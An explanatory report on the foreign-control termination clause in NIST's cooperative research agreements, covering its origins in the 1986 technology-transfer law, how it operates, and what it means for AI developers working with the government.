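# Foreign-control termination clauses in US government research agreements, and how they apply to AI developers

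## Government research agreements and the foreign-control clause

A foreign-control termination clause lets a US government agency end a research agreement if a foreign company or government gains control of the agency's outside partner, which is usually a company. The version that matters most for artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST puts the clause in its standard research agreement and included it in the 2023 agreement for its AI consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations that work with NIST on how to measure AI systems.

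The clause is one sentence in a ten-page contract, and its purpose is hard to understand without knowing the type of contract and what the partner gains from it.

### Why agencies do research with companies

Government laboratories have instruments and specialists that few companies would pay for on their own. Companies have products, money and, in some fields, the technology itself. NIST's job includes anticipating the measurements and standards that industry will need, which is hard to do without working with industry. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Annual Report on Technology Transfer* (2025) lists individual companies and groups of companies first among NIST's outside partners. The National Cancer Institute's *CRADA Information Sheet* (2024) gives two reasons for the type of research agreement the institute uses: the government laboratory can promise a company an exclusive option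 on resulting inventions, and it can accept the company's money to pay for the work.

A government agency that wants to study the most capable AI models has to get them from the companies that build them. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites Stanford University figures that put industry's share of notable AI models at nearly 90 percent in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, arranged roughly this kind of access with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements, which the centre announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, provide for evaluations of models before release and for other research.

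### The main kinds of agreement

Government research agreements take several forms, and much depends on which one an agency has signed. When the government is paying, the form usually depends on what it is paying for and how closely the agency expects to be involved. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, an agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to buy goods or services for its own benefit. It uses a grant when it mainly wants to support someone else's work for a public purpose and does not expect to be closely involved, which leaves the recipient fairly free to decide how to do the work. If the agency does expect to be closely involved, it uses a cooperative agreement instead.

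A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, has a confusingly similar name but works differently. Under the definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a federal laboratory contributes staff, services, facilities, equipment or intellectual property to a joint project, but no funds. The outside partner, which NIST's contracts call the Collaborator, can contribute all of those things and money as well. According to NIST's guide, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), the work may happen at NIST, at the partner's laboratory or at both. The U.S. Department of Commerce counted 2,620 active CRADAs at NIST in the 2024 fiscal year, but that number includes routine jobs such as calibrating instruments and accrediting testing laboratories.

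An other transaction agreement is one that is none of the types above. In 1989 Congress gave the Defense Department's advanced research agency the power to use these agreements for research projects, and later extended that power to the whole department and to prototypes and production. The agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government buying. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) says the two sides can therefore start from a "blank sheet of paper". The company gets paid without having to follow some accounting and intellectual-property rules that put many firms off government work. The government gets to work with firms that might otherwise stay away, but GAO warns that there may be less accountability and transparency. The Defense Department, the heaviest user discussed here, committed $1.8 billion through prototype and production agreements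 of this type in 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024.

According to GAO, in July 2025 the department awarded other transaction agreements to four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic, one of the four, said that over two years it would build prototypes adapted to the department's data, and that the two sides would exchange technical insights and performance data. Officials negotiate the terms of such agreements case by case, so the only way to know whether one has a foreign-control clause is to read it.

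The lightest form of agreement is the memorandum of understanding (MOU), which sets out in writing how two parties intend to work together and often imposes few or no binding duties. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) announced an MOU "to explore opportunities" for more joint work on AI and advanced computing. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the partners in the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science, and FedScoop reported that all 24 had signed memorandums. If an MOU imposes no obligations, a right to terminate it has little practical effect.

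### What changes hands under a CRADA

Suppose that a company of forty people makes laser sensors whose readings drift, and that it signs a CRADA with NIST to find out why. (The company is invented; the terms are those of the standard contract, NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018).)

NIST scientists work on the company's problem, using equipment the company probably could not afford. The company's staff may also work on NIST property, under the same safety, security and conduct rules as NIST personnel. They will learn a good deal there that never appears in a report, such as which measurement methods NIST tried and abandoned.

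The two sides also agree to exchange all the data they record during the project, including software, and each may use it for its own purposes as long as that use is consistent with its duties under the agreement. NIST can protect information from the project against disclosure for up to five years, and neither side may publish project data until the other has had thirty days to check the draft for trade secrets and unprotected inventions. The sensor company therefore learns what NIST has found before its competitors do, in some cases years before.

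The company also gets rights to inventions from the project. Each side owns what its own people invent, and they share what they invent together. The company has an option to license NIST's inventions, and NIST's share of the joint ones, for commercial use within the field of the research plan, and it can ask for an exclusive licence. Once the company receives notice of a plan to file a full patent application, it has three months to take up the option. The two sides then have six months to agree terms, with a possible extension of three months. If they fail, NIST may license its rights to somebody else. The U.S. Code requires federal laboratories to offer CRADA partners an option of this kind. The agreement conveys no rights to anything that NIST invented outside the project, and the company must make products based on CRADA inventions substantially in the United States.

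The government also benefits from the agreement. It may receive money, staff and equipment from the company, and it keeps any equipment it buys with the company's money. It can see the confidential company information that the research requires, but it promises to use that information only for the research. It can use the project data, and it receives a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the company's own project inventions anywhere in the world for research or other government purposes. For example, a federal laboratory can keep using the improved sensor design indefinitely without paying for the patent.

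The same headings apply to an AI developer as to the sensor company, but their contents differ. The project data might be unpublished test results. The know-how might be an understanding of how government evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities and what those tests miss. For the government, the most valuable contribution would probably be access to the model.

### Why a new owner matters

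Suppose a foreign company buys all the shares in the sensor firm. NIST's partner is legally still the company that signed, so the agreement continues. Rules against transferring a contract do not usually prevent this. The National Cancer Institute's terms, for example, require a partner to get the government's written consent before transferring a CRADA to anyone but an affiliate. But a company normally keeps its contracts when its shares are sold, so there is no transfer that would require consent.

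The firm now takes orders from a new owner, which can replace the directors and decide what the firm makes. The owner can ask for the project data, which the firm holds lawfully and may use for its own purposes. It can also have the firm take up its option on the next NIST patent. If the owner answers to a foreign government, that government may be able to ask for the same things. Hardly any of this requires theft or a breach of contract, so a clause against misuse would be a poor substitute for one about ownership.

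Checks at the start of a project cannot deal with this either. Agencies ask applicants for research money about their foreign ties, some more thoroughly than others. GAO (2026) reviewed two research programmes for small businesses and found that only three of twelve recommended practices for managing foreign risk were in place at all the participating agencies by August 2025. But even a perfect questionnaire describes the company only as it was when the form was filled in, so a takeover two years later would make the answers out of date.

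Companies already under foreign control can sign the standard NIST form, which has a box for them, so the clause is not a ban on foreign partners. Its purpose is to keep NIST from ending up with a partner it did not choose. Many foreign takeovers are harmless. The buyer may come from a friendly country, leave the researchers alone and spend more on the project than the old owner did. The clause permits NIST to end the agreement but does not require it to, so NIST can continue working with the company in such cases.

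### Control, FOCI, CFIUS and export control

Four terms from neighbouring areas of law come up again and again in this subject, and they are easy to confuse.

Control is the power to decide important matters for a company. The clearest way to have it is to own a majority of the voting shares, but special voting rights, board seats or a contract can give the same power to someone who owns much less. An owner can also hold control indirectly, through a chain of other companies. Legal tests for control differ, and NIST's standard agreement uses the word without defining it.

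Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is the test the government applies to companies that handle classified information. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work, even if that power has never been used. Officials also use the term for unclassified research funding, where agencies do not all use the same tools to vet foreign applicants, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Strengthening Interagency Collaboration to Prevent Foreign Interference in R&D Funding*.

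The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers and some smaller foreign investments for national security risks. It can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the buyer to sell. CFIUS reviews only the purchase, so NIST could still end its research agreement with the company after CFIUS clears the deal.

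Export controls restrict sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad. Showing controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. NIST's partners promise to obey these rules even after the agreement ends, but much technical data needs no export licence for most destinations, so a new foreign owner could legally receive it.

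### What remains to settle

Either side can already leave a NIST CRADA on thirty days' notice without giving a reason, so the foreign-control clause appears to save the agency only a month. Whether it does more depends on why the government wanted this power, how the clause works from signature to termination, and how anyone establishes that a partner has come under foreign control. Other agencies have written different terms for the same problem, and past foreign takeovers of government research partners give some evidence of how agencies respond.

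For AI, the first question is whether the agreements that frontier developers have signed contain the clause. Where they do, if a developer comes under foreign control, the government would have more reason to test its models, but ending the research agreement could remove the access needed to test them.

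## The legal origin of the clause and the national-security reasoning

The words "foreign company or government" in NIST's clause come from the 1986 law that created CRADAs. Congress used them there to describe one kind of applicant, not to set grounds for ending an agreement. If a company under foreign control wants to do research with a federal laboratory, the laboratory's director is supposed to consider whether the foreign government gives Americans the same opportunity. The senators behind the wording had Japanese competition in mind. The national-security argument for a termination clause therefore needs separate support.

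### What the statute requires

The provision, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(4), applies when a laboratory director decides which CRADAs to sign. In its current form, it requires the director to give special consideration to small businesses and to prefer business units in the United States that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there. If the applicant is "subject to the control of a foreign company or government", the director must also, "as appropriate", consider whether that government permits Americans to enter into research and licensing agreements of the same kind.

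The preference depends on where a business operates and where it will manufacture, so a Japanese-owned factory in Ohio can qualify for it. The question about foreign control concerns only a foreign government's policy on access to research, so a director would ask it about a maker of weather balloons just as much as about a maker of missile parts. The statute defines four terms, but control is not one of them.

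The section neither requires nor forbids a termination clause. Congress left most of the contract to the agencies, which may issue regulations but do not have to. The *Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986* (U.S. Congress, 1986), which created CRADAs, allowed the Commerce Department to circulate model terms to other agencies "for use on a voluntary basis". An agency head can reserve the right to reject or change an agreement, but only for thirty days after the laboratory submits it, so the agency cannot use that right if the partner is bought two years later. The power to terminate over foreign control therefore comes from the contract, although agencies borrowed the statute's vocabulary for the clause.

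If a partner with an exclusive licence to a laboratory's invention breaks its promise to manufacture in the United States, the government can, in exceptional circumstances, make it license the invention to someone else. The 1986 act had no such remedy, so Congress must have added it later. Congress did not give the government a similar specific power against partners that come under foreign ownership.

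### The worry about Japan

The phrase entered the bill on 9 August 1986, when the Senate adopted an amendment from Bob Dole, the Republican majority leader, and Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat from West Virginia (Congressional Record, *Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986*, 1986). Dole said that countries like Japan had become very strong competitors and that the United States should perhaps be less free with its research, especially in high technology. He also put into the record a Washington Post article about American universities, in which the writer complained that foreign engineering students would go home and "kick the stuffing out of" American companies.

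Rockefeller cited figures showing that in 1983 the United States transferred six times as much electronics technology to Japan as it acquired from there, and almost eight times as much machine-tool technology. Japanese buyers spent 191 billion yen on American technology that year, while Japan sold 52 billion yen's worth to the United States. Rockefeller thought the imbalance would cost the country foreign markets and jobs at home. The figures are weak evidence that Japanese companies were getting American technology for nothing, because they measure technology the companies paid for. They also do not separate federal laboratories from private sellers.

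American companies and researchers believed that laboratories with Japanese government support were closed to them, and Japanese law kept foreigners from acquiring government-owned patents. Rockefeller wanted American laboratory directors to be able to ask for something in return, but he called the provision "entirely discretionary" and said it would not shut out foreigners whose governments refused. He mentioned the military only as an exception, saying that the US government otherwise placed few restrictions on foreign access to technology from its laboratories.

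He also said that the provision would apply to American subsidiaries of foreign companies, which is probably the most important point for termination clauses. The word "control" was there from the beginning so that officials could consider who was in charge of a company, even if it had an American address.

The amendment put the words in a list of things that a laboratory "may" do. The final act put them in a list of things that a director "shall" do, but added "as appropriate", so the practical difference is small. The negotiators who combined the House and Senate bills returned to "may" in their report, which said that laboratories "may examine" a foreign government's willingness to open its own laboratories to American firms (U.S. Congress, 1986). They also wanted to make CRADAs as easy as possible for companies to enter. Senator Ernest Hollings, who presented the negotiated bill in October,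 described an economy facing "unprecedented foreign competition" and pointed out that federal laboratories spent about $18 billion and employed a sixth of the nation's scientists and engineers (Congressional Record, 1986).

### What Reagan's order added

Ronald Reagan implemented the act with Executive Order 12591 on 10 April 1987. Section 4 of the order covers organisations that a foreign company or government controls "directly or indirectly", which includes control through a chain of holding companies (Reagan Library, 1987). An agency negotiating with such an organisation has to consult the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, and give "appropriate consideration" to several factors.

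One factor is reciprocity, in a slightly stronger form than in the statute. The agency considers whether the foreign companies or governments "permit and encourage" Americans to enter into similar agreements on a comparable basis. Another is whether the foreign government has policies to protect American intellectual property. If the research involves data, technologies or products under national-security export controls, the agency also considers whether that government does enough to keep strategic technology from reaching prohibited destinations. A government could show this by taking part in COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries.

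The item on strategic technology brings security into the rules on foreign partners. It addresses the risk that a company in an allied country learns something at an American laboratory and that knowledge then reaches Moscow. Section 8 of the order separately allows an agency head to exclude any technology whose transfer would harm national security.

The order is still mostly about trade. Agencies have to consult a trade negotiator rather than the secretary of defense, and Reagan's accompanying statement (Reagan Library, 1987) describes all the provisions as designed to keep the country "on the leading edge of international competition". As in the statute, agencies consider foreign control when they negotiate or sign an agreement. The order has no rule for a partner whose ownership changes later.

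### Whether the complaint was true

Two years after the debate, GAO examined how much foreigners were gaining from federal laboratories. For *Technology Transfer* (1988), it surveyed 50 of the larger laboratories and visited eight. The 50 laboratories had hosted 5,677 foreign researchers in the 1986 fiscal year, 30 percent of all their outside researchers. Japan sent the most, with 758, followed by the United Kingdom with 448 and China with 438. More than 80 percent of the outside researchers, American and foreign, came from universities and other non-profit organisations, so the typical visitor did not work for a foreign company.

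Research managers at the eight laboratories told GAO that reciprocity had not been a problem and that the United States had gained more from the exchanges than the foreigners had. In April 1988 the Commerce Department published a request for information on whether foreign laboratories had denied American businesses and universities access, and it had received two responses by late July.

This is decent evidence against the senators, but it has limits. Managers of government laboratories were not the people Japanese laboratories would have turned away, and they had an interest in keeping their visitors. The Commerce Department's request was a more direct test, although people can easily miss a notice in the Federal Register. Still, two responses is not many for a problem that the Senate majority leader considered serious enough to legislate about. The administration pursued reciprocity anyway.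 In June 1988 Reagan and the Japanese prime minister, Noboru Takeshita, signed a science agreement covering intellectual property rights and American access to Japanese research facilities.

### From trade to security

The trade purpose gives an agency a modest reason to want a termination clause. A laboratory director considers reciprocity before signing an agreement, so a company from a country whose laboratories are closed to American firms could avoid that review by buying an American firm that already has a CRADA. A right to end the agreement would let the laboratory consider reciprocity after the purchase.

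The security argument for the clause is that an agency needs a way to end the agreement if its partner gets a new owner. The agency vets the partner only once, before signing. A later owner inherits the partner's access to the laboratory and its know-how, and gains influence over the staff who do the work.

The security argument and the trade argument apply to different buyers. In 1986 Japan was a military ally whose laboratories Americans thought were closed, so a Japanese buyer was a trade problem but hardly a security one. A hostile government could pass the reciprocity test by opening all its civilian laboratories to Americans, and an agency would still have good reason not to want it to take over a research partner. A finding under the statute's test is therefore a poor guide to whether a takeover is dangerous.

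The claim that agencies vet only once is roughly right. The Defense Department has one of the more developed systems for reviewing research proposals, and it does so before the award. According to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, officials look at participation in malign foreign talent programmes, funding from countries or organisations of concern, foreign patent applications, and affiliations with certain foreign entities. An agency could repeat the check every year, which would weaken the argument. But more frequent checks would also make a right to terminate more valuable, because discovering a bad new owner is of little use unless the agency can act on it.

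A new owner gets access to project data and licence options along with the company, for the reasons the sensor firm illustrated. It may lose some of the know-how, because much of that is in the heads of a few engineers who may resign when the company is sold. Its influence over staff is harder to measure and potentially more worrying. The owner decides who gets promoted and which employees work at the government laboratory, and it could ask them to take an interest in things outside the project. Employees who would never steal a document might still answer their boss's questions about the laboratory's work.

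This argument matters only if the laboratory has something that the owner could not easily get in another way. Much government research is published in journals, where anyone can read it without the expense of buying a company. The thousands of foreign researchers at federal laboratories in 1986 also had access without buying anything. The argument is therefore weak for basic science and much stronger for projects with unpublished results, confidential methods or regular contact with government specialists. Many CRADAs involve at least one of these.

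Even then, the agency may not need the power to end the agreement. It could narrow the project or keep certain people out of the laboratory, and CFIUS might impose conditions on the purchase. But the statute requires the agency to offer CRADA partners a licence option, with no exception for a partner that has come under foreign control. The partner would therefore keep getting options on new government inventions as long as the joint research continued, and the obvious way to prevent this is to end the research.

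That is a good reason for an agency to be able to end an agreement. But some agencies, such as NIST, can already do so without giving a reason, so it does not by itself justify a separate right to terminate over foreign control.

### What ending an agreement can stop

Termination affects only future work. The laboratory can stop sharing new results and admitting the company's employees, and it will make no more inventions under the agreement. But the company's engineers still know what they learned, including which approaches failed, so termination cannot keep the new owner from getting knowledge the company already had when it was bought.

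Suppose a foreign buyer completes its purchase of the sensor company two years into the company's three-year project. If NIST ends the agreement a month later, the buyer misses eleven months of research but has access to whatever the company learned in the first twenty-five. If the purchase had come three months into the project, NIST could have withheld nearly everything. The value of the clause depends heavily on timing, and also on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Losing eleven months of research could hurt the buyer a good deal in a field where results are stale within a year, but the buyer might barely notice in a slow-moving one.

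GAO found a similar weakness in 1988. NASA had a programme that gave American organisations early access to commercially promising results and kept them from foreigners for two years. If a recipient passed results to foreign groups, NASA could only enforce the restriction by removing that recipient from the distribution list, which would not recover the results the foreign groups already had.

The government has to use other tools to protect knowledge that the partner already has. Confidentiality duties and export controls can restrict its disclosure even after the agreement ends. CFIUS can act before a purchase is complete, which is the best time to prevent a transfer of know-how. A termination clause might also discourage some buyers, since access that the government can withdraw is worth less to them. This effect is probably small, because most buyers of a technology company mainly want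 its products, patents and customers.

### The Pentagon's order to 30 universities

The US government took a much more forceful approach to foreign research ties in 2026. On 17 August, according to Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026), the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) announced that it had directed about 30 American universities to review their collaborations with certain foreign institutions and to report by 31 August what they found and what they had done about it. Most of the foreign institutions were on a list that the department had updated in July, which names 130 universities and research institutes in China, Russia and Iran. The department says it listed them because their activities increase the risk that someone will misappropriate research funded by the US government.

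To remain eligible for federal research funding, each university had to audit its foreign collaborations, assess whether they exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, and adopt a plan to reduce the risk. The Department of War said this included ending "problematic partnerships". Physics World reported that losing military research money could close entire research groups or departments. Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Johns Hopkins were among the 30. According to DefenseScoop, neither the department nor the official who named universities to reporters explained the selection.

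According to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), the department announced on 19 October that all 30 universities had fully dealt with the relationships that the audits identified. The universities had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of which were precautionary and involved foreign organisations not specifically on the list.

Universities evidently can end partnerships quickly when their funding depends on it. The number of terminations is poor evidence of danger, though, because universities under that pressure have a strong incentive to drop harmless partners as well as harmful ones. In *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, Hollingsworth (2026) reported that Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college and university presidents, objected that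 the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said the council had helped develop the first version of the list and that most of its members had since moved away from partnerships with the institutions on it. She also worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships that predated the list.

The order is limited evidence about foreign-control termination clauses because it differs from them in two ways. The Pentagon told universities to end their ties with other organisations, but control of the universities themselves had not changed. A termination clause applies when the government's own partner comes under foreign control. The Pentagon could also threaten to withhold money, whereas a laboratory pays its CRADA partner nothing and can mainly withhold the research.

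The order is therefore good evidence that the government worries about foreign access to research and is willing to review relationships long after they began. It does not show that foreign investors buy companies to gain access to government research. Evidence for that would have to come from actual purchases, including foreign takeovers of research partners.

### The case for open research

The Department of War accepts much of the case for openness. Its 2026 rules for reviewing research proposals describe international collaboration as "an important mechanism" for taking part in world science and advancing fundamental research. Under the same rules, writing a paper or sharing a patent with a foreign researcher is not enough on its own to deny a project funding. After the August order, experts told Times Higher Education that the "steady erosion" of US-China research ties was damaging both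 countries' interests (*Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*, 2026).

The laboratory managers whom GAO interviewed in 1988 made a practical version of this argument. They said foreign researchers helped them do their own jobs, so formal restrictions would be counterproductive. Laboratories had limited space for visitors, and the managers preferred to control foreign access by filling more of that space with Americans. Of the 50 laboratories surveyed, 24 had started programmes since 1980 to attract researchers from American businesses. GAO also considered it a benefit to the United States that many foreign researchers stayed to work there.

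Reciprocity is partly an argument for openness. Rockefeller warned that the United States was "no longer self-sufficient in technology" and needed access to what others developed. A separate policy in the U.S. Code calls for access and the flow of scientific information under international science agreements to be as "equitable and reciprocal" as practicable. A government that wants foreign laboratories to admit Americans has to be careful about excluding foreigners from its own. If NIST ended an agreement every time a Japanese or German company bought one of its partners, Japan and Germany could reasonably do the same when American companies bought theirs.

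The case for openness is strongest for basic research, whose results everyone expects to publish. The managers in 1988 supported open exchange in basic science, but those at several laboratories, including the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), were more cautious about technology with commercial potential. CRADAs, with their early results and licence options, often involve such technology.

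## How the NIST clause works, from signature to termination

The foreign-control clause is older than the current interest in AI. It appears in nearly the same words in NIST's *Cooperative Research & Development Agreement* (2009), in the NIST (2015) template and in article 8.2 of the 2018 template. NIST also put it in article 6.3 of the 2023 agreement for its AI consortium.

NIST uses the clause even where espionage seems unlikely. Laboratories that test dietary supplements accept it when they join one NIST consortium, as do members of a food-testing consortium that NIST announced in May 2026. Because the clause is standard text, its presence in an AI agreement is not evidence that anyone at NIST was thinking about foreign owners of AI developers.

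### What the company certifies

Every NIST CRADA comes with a form, Appendix A, on which the company ticks statements about itself. In the 2018 template, NIST asks whether the company is organised under the laws of an American state or territory and whether it has a manufacturing presence in the United States. The company can certify that no foreign government or foreign company controls it, directly or indirectly. A company that is controlled by a foreign company ticks a different box and names the country. Other boxes cover companies organised under foreign law and companies that a foreign government owns "partially or wholly".

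Several of these statements can be true at once. If a foreign state's investment fund held 2 percent of the sensor company from the earlier example, the company could truthfully certify both that a foreign government partly owned it and that no foreign government controlled it. The form covers ownership and control separately but explains neither, so the company has to interpret both words itself.

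The agreement takes effect only when everyone has signed. For NIST, the chief counsel, the laboratory director and the head of the office that manages partnerships must all sign, so each has a chance to see whether the company has ticked a foreign-control box before the research begins.

The 2009 form was stricter. A company under foreign control had to certify that it was incorporated and had a manufacturing presence in the United States, and that the foreign government allowed Americans to enter into cooperative and licensing agreements. The last condition was the reciprocity test from the 1986 act, except that the company had to vouch for the government's policy. By 2018 NIST had dropped the reciprocity statement and turned the other two into boxes that any company could tick. The law still requires the laboratory director to consider reciprocity where appropriate, so NIST presumably gets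 the information another way.

According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, updated in July 2026, the agency encourages organisations outside the United States to apply to the consortium and screens every applicant before inviting it to sign. The ticked boxes are therefore only part of the evidence, but the page does not describe the screening.

### Thirty days to report a new owner

Under the 2018 template, the company must tell NIST within thirty days of "any change relevant to" its information in Appendix A. The AI consortium agreement has a similar thirty-day duty. In 2009, NIST explicitly required the company to report foreign control. Older NIST agreements contain the same promise, and Law Insider's *Foreign Control/Ownership* collects the wording from four contracts.

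The newer wording is vaguer but probably covers more. If a foreign government bought 3 percent of the sensor company, the statement about partial government ownership would become true and the company should report the purchase, even though a stake that small would rarely amount to control. NIST can therefore learn about foreign investment before it has any right to terminate over it.

The main weakness is that the thirty days for reporting a change start only when it happens. A company that has agreed to a takeover does not have to tell NIST before the sale, so a foreign buyer could own the company for a month before NIST hears about it. The template also sets no specific penalty for a late report. But NIST's right to terminate does not depend on the report, so NIST could terminate after learning of the change from a newspaper article.

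NIST also learns about some takeovers through routine paperwork. In the summer of 2026, it was sending amended agreements to members of the AI consortium and asked any member whose name had changed to explain why. If the reason was a merger or acquisition, the member was supposed to say so and attach a press release or legal notice. This process would miss a takeover in which the buyer acquired all the shares but kept the company's name, as is fairly common with well-known technology companies.

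### What the clause lets NIST do

Under article 8.2, NIST may terminate the agreement immediately if "direct or indirect control" of its partner "is transferred" to a foreign company or government. The same applies if the partner was already under foreign control when the agreement took effect and control then passes to a different foreign company or government.

The word "may" leaves the decision entirely to NIST. The agency does not have to find that the takeover is dangerous, consult another department or hear the company's side. The clause names no countries, so NIST has the same right to terminate whether the buyer is Canadian or Chinese, and it must judge for itself which foreign owners are a concern.

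NIST has no deadline for using its right to terminate. If it learned of a takeover and continued the research for a year, the company might argue that NIST had accepted the new owner. NIST could avoid that argument by giving ordinary notice.

NIST may also terminate the agreement if a foreign group buys the partner's American parent, even though the partner's immediate owner stays the same, because indirect control counts.

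Covering changes from one foreign owner to another makes sense, because an agency that agreed to work with a Danish company's subsidiary has not agreed to work with a later buyer. The 2018 template handles this slightly worse than its predecessors. NIST (2015) covered any partner "already controlled" by a foreign company or government, while the 2018 text covers only partners that were under foreign control when the agreement took effect.

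An American company might sign a CRADA, be bought by a Dutch group without objection from NIST, and then be sold to a Chinese group a year later. The 2015 wording clearly applies to the second sale. In the 2018 wording, the part about changes between foreign owners does not fit, because the company was American-controlled at the start. NIST would have to rely on the more general words about control passing to a foreign company. Those words fit, but the company could reply that if they covered sales between foreign owners, the rest of the sentence would have no purpose, and courts try to avoid reading contracts that way.

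NIST would probably win this argument, and the problem seems unintended. The later agreements for dietary supplements and food testing use the "already controlled" wording.

### Owners and deals the wording may miss

The agreement does not define control, but even with a perfect definition, some foreign takeovers would fit the clause badly.

"Transferred" suggests that somebody had control and passed it to somebody else, as when a company's owners sell all their shares. The word fits less naturally when a foreign fund buys a few percent of a listed company every year until it can outvote the other shareholders. None of the sellers had control, so it is hard to say who transferred it. The same difficulty arises when a company issues a large block of new shares to a foreign investor, or when an American parent company moves its legal home abroad and the same people stay in charge.

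The title of article 8.2, "Termination After Change of Control", would cover these cases more clearly than the article's text does. But NIST cannot rely on the title, because under article 11.4 of the same template, titles do not affect the agreement's interpretation.

The clause also omits foreign individuals. If a foreign billionaire bought the sensor company personally, the clause would not apply, because control would have passed to neither a company nor a government. If the billionaire held the shares through a company in Luxembourg, the clause would apply, because a foreign company would then have control. If the holding company were in Delaware, the clause probably would not apply. There is no obvious security reason to treat these three purchases differently. Appendix A has the same gap, so a company owned by a foreign individual can truthfully certify that no foreign company or government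 controls it.

The clause also does not apply to arguably the most worrying kind of partner, a company that was secretly under foreign control from the start. Its certification would be false, but control would not have passed to anyone after the agreement took effect.

These gaps are less serious than they look, partly because of the template's article on disputes. Disagreements under the agreement, such as whether control has passed, go to the people who signed the agreement. If they cannot reach a joint decision, either side may terminate immediately. Until then, both sides must keep working as directed by the head of the NIST unit involved. A company that kept insisting its new owner did not really control it would therefore give NIST another way to end the agreement immediately.

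### How much the clause adds to ordinary notice

The other reason is that NIST can always terminate on thirty days' notice under article 8.1. In its food-testing agreement, NIST states explicitly that this right can be used without cause. NIST could use it against the secretly foreign company, the billionaire and the slowly growing fund without proving anything about them.

The template has one list of terms that continue after the agreement ends, and it applies to every kind of termination. A company that loses its agreement because of a foreign takeover therefore keeps everything it would have kept after ordinary notice. The clause changes only how soon the agreement can end.

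During the month-long notice period, the company's staff may continue working at NIST, the two sides must still exchange their data, and the company's licence option still covers any invention a NIST scientist conceives. But NIST supervises the research, controls its own buildings and owes only "reasonable efforts", so a laboratory director could probably ensure that very little happens that month, although refusing to hand over project data would be a breach.

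NIST can also give ordinary notice before a takeover is complete, whereas the clause applies only once control has passed. Buyers and sellers often sign a contract months before the shares change hands, so if NIST hears about the sale early enough, it can end the agreement before the sale closes.

Suppose the sensor company's three-year CRADA took effect on 2 June 2025. On 2 March 2026 its owners sign a contract to sell all their shares to a foreign laser manufacturer, and the sale completes on 1 June. The company then has until 1 July to report its new owner. The table shows the last day of the agreement if NIST acts on the day it learns of the sale or, if the clause does not yet apply, on the day the sale completes.

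| NIST learns of the sale | Last day with ordinary notice | Last day under the clause | Days of access the clause takes from the new owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, when the owners sign | 1 April | 1 June | 0 |
| 15 May | 14 June | 1 June | 13 |
| 1 June, at completion | 1 July | 1 June | 30 |
| 1 July, from the company's report | 31 July | 1 July | 30 |

If NIST learns of the sale in March, ordinary notice is the better choice, since it ends the agreement two months before the buyer takes over. The clause becomes useful when NIST finds out less than thirty days before completion, and it ends the agreement at most thirty days sooner than ordinary notice would. In the last row, the buyer has a month of access even with the clause, because the company took all the time it was allowed for reporting.

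So the clause is most useful for deals that get little publicity, such as the sale of a private company whose owners sign and complete on the same day. It would be less useful for the takeover of a large, famous company, which would be in the news for months.

Using the clause also has a small disadvantage. Unlike with ordinary notice, NIST has to assert that control has passed to a foreign company or government, and the company can dispute that. NIST could address this by sending one letter that terminates under the clause and also gives thirty days' notice in case the clause does not apply.

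The clause may be useful before anyone invokes it. A buyer's lawyers normally search a company's contracts for terms that a change of owner would trigger, and article 8.2 is easy to find. A buyer that cared about the NIST research might then approach the agency before completing the purchase. The general right to leave on thirty days' notice is much less likely to prompt that conversation, because so many contracts include such a right.

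### Refusing an amendment

The consortium agreements give NIST another way to terminate immediately. Managing different terms for different members would be inconvenient, so NIST's template for cybersecurity consortia lets it propose identical changes to all members. NIST can then immediately terminate the agreement of any member that does not sign by a deadline NIST sets. The AI consortium agreement also lets NIST terminate if a member does not sign an amendment.

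This power became relevant in May 2026, when NIST renamed and broadened the AI consortium. NIST (2026) told existing members that they did not need to reapply but had to sign an amendment. By the end of July, it had sent drafts of the amendment to all original members with active agreements.

NIST could not easily use an amendment to remove one member, because the template for cybersecurity consortia requires the same changes for everyone. But it could ask all members to accept a new duty, such as reporting foreign investors earlier, and a member that refused would lose its place without any argument about whether it was under foreign control. A round of amendments is also a natural time for NIST to check who now owns each member.

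The food-testing agreement lets federal agencies that join the consortium end their participation immediately, for any reason, by giving written notice. NIST did not reserve that right for itself. If it had, it would not need the foreign-control clause.

### Selling the business instead of the shares

Everything so far assumes that the buyer acquires the company. A buyer can instead acquire one of the company's businesses, including its equipment, patents, staff and contracts, while the old owners keep the company. The rules on transferring the agreement then matter, and they differ sharply between the 2018 template and the AI consortium agreement.

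Both NIST's CRADA template and the AI consortium agreement generally forbid a company to transfer the agreement without NIST's written consent. The template makes an exception for a successor that takes over "a substantial portion" of the business to which the CRADA relates. A sensor company that signed the template could therefore sell its sensor business to a foreign manufacturer and transfer the CRADA with it, without asking NIST. The AI consortium agreement has no such exception, so NIST could refuse the transfer.

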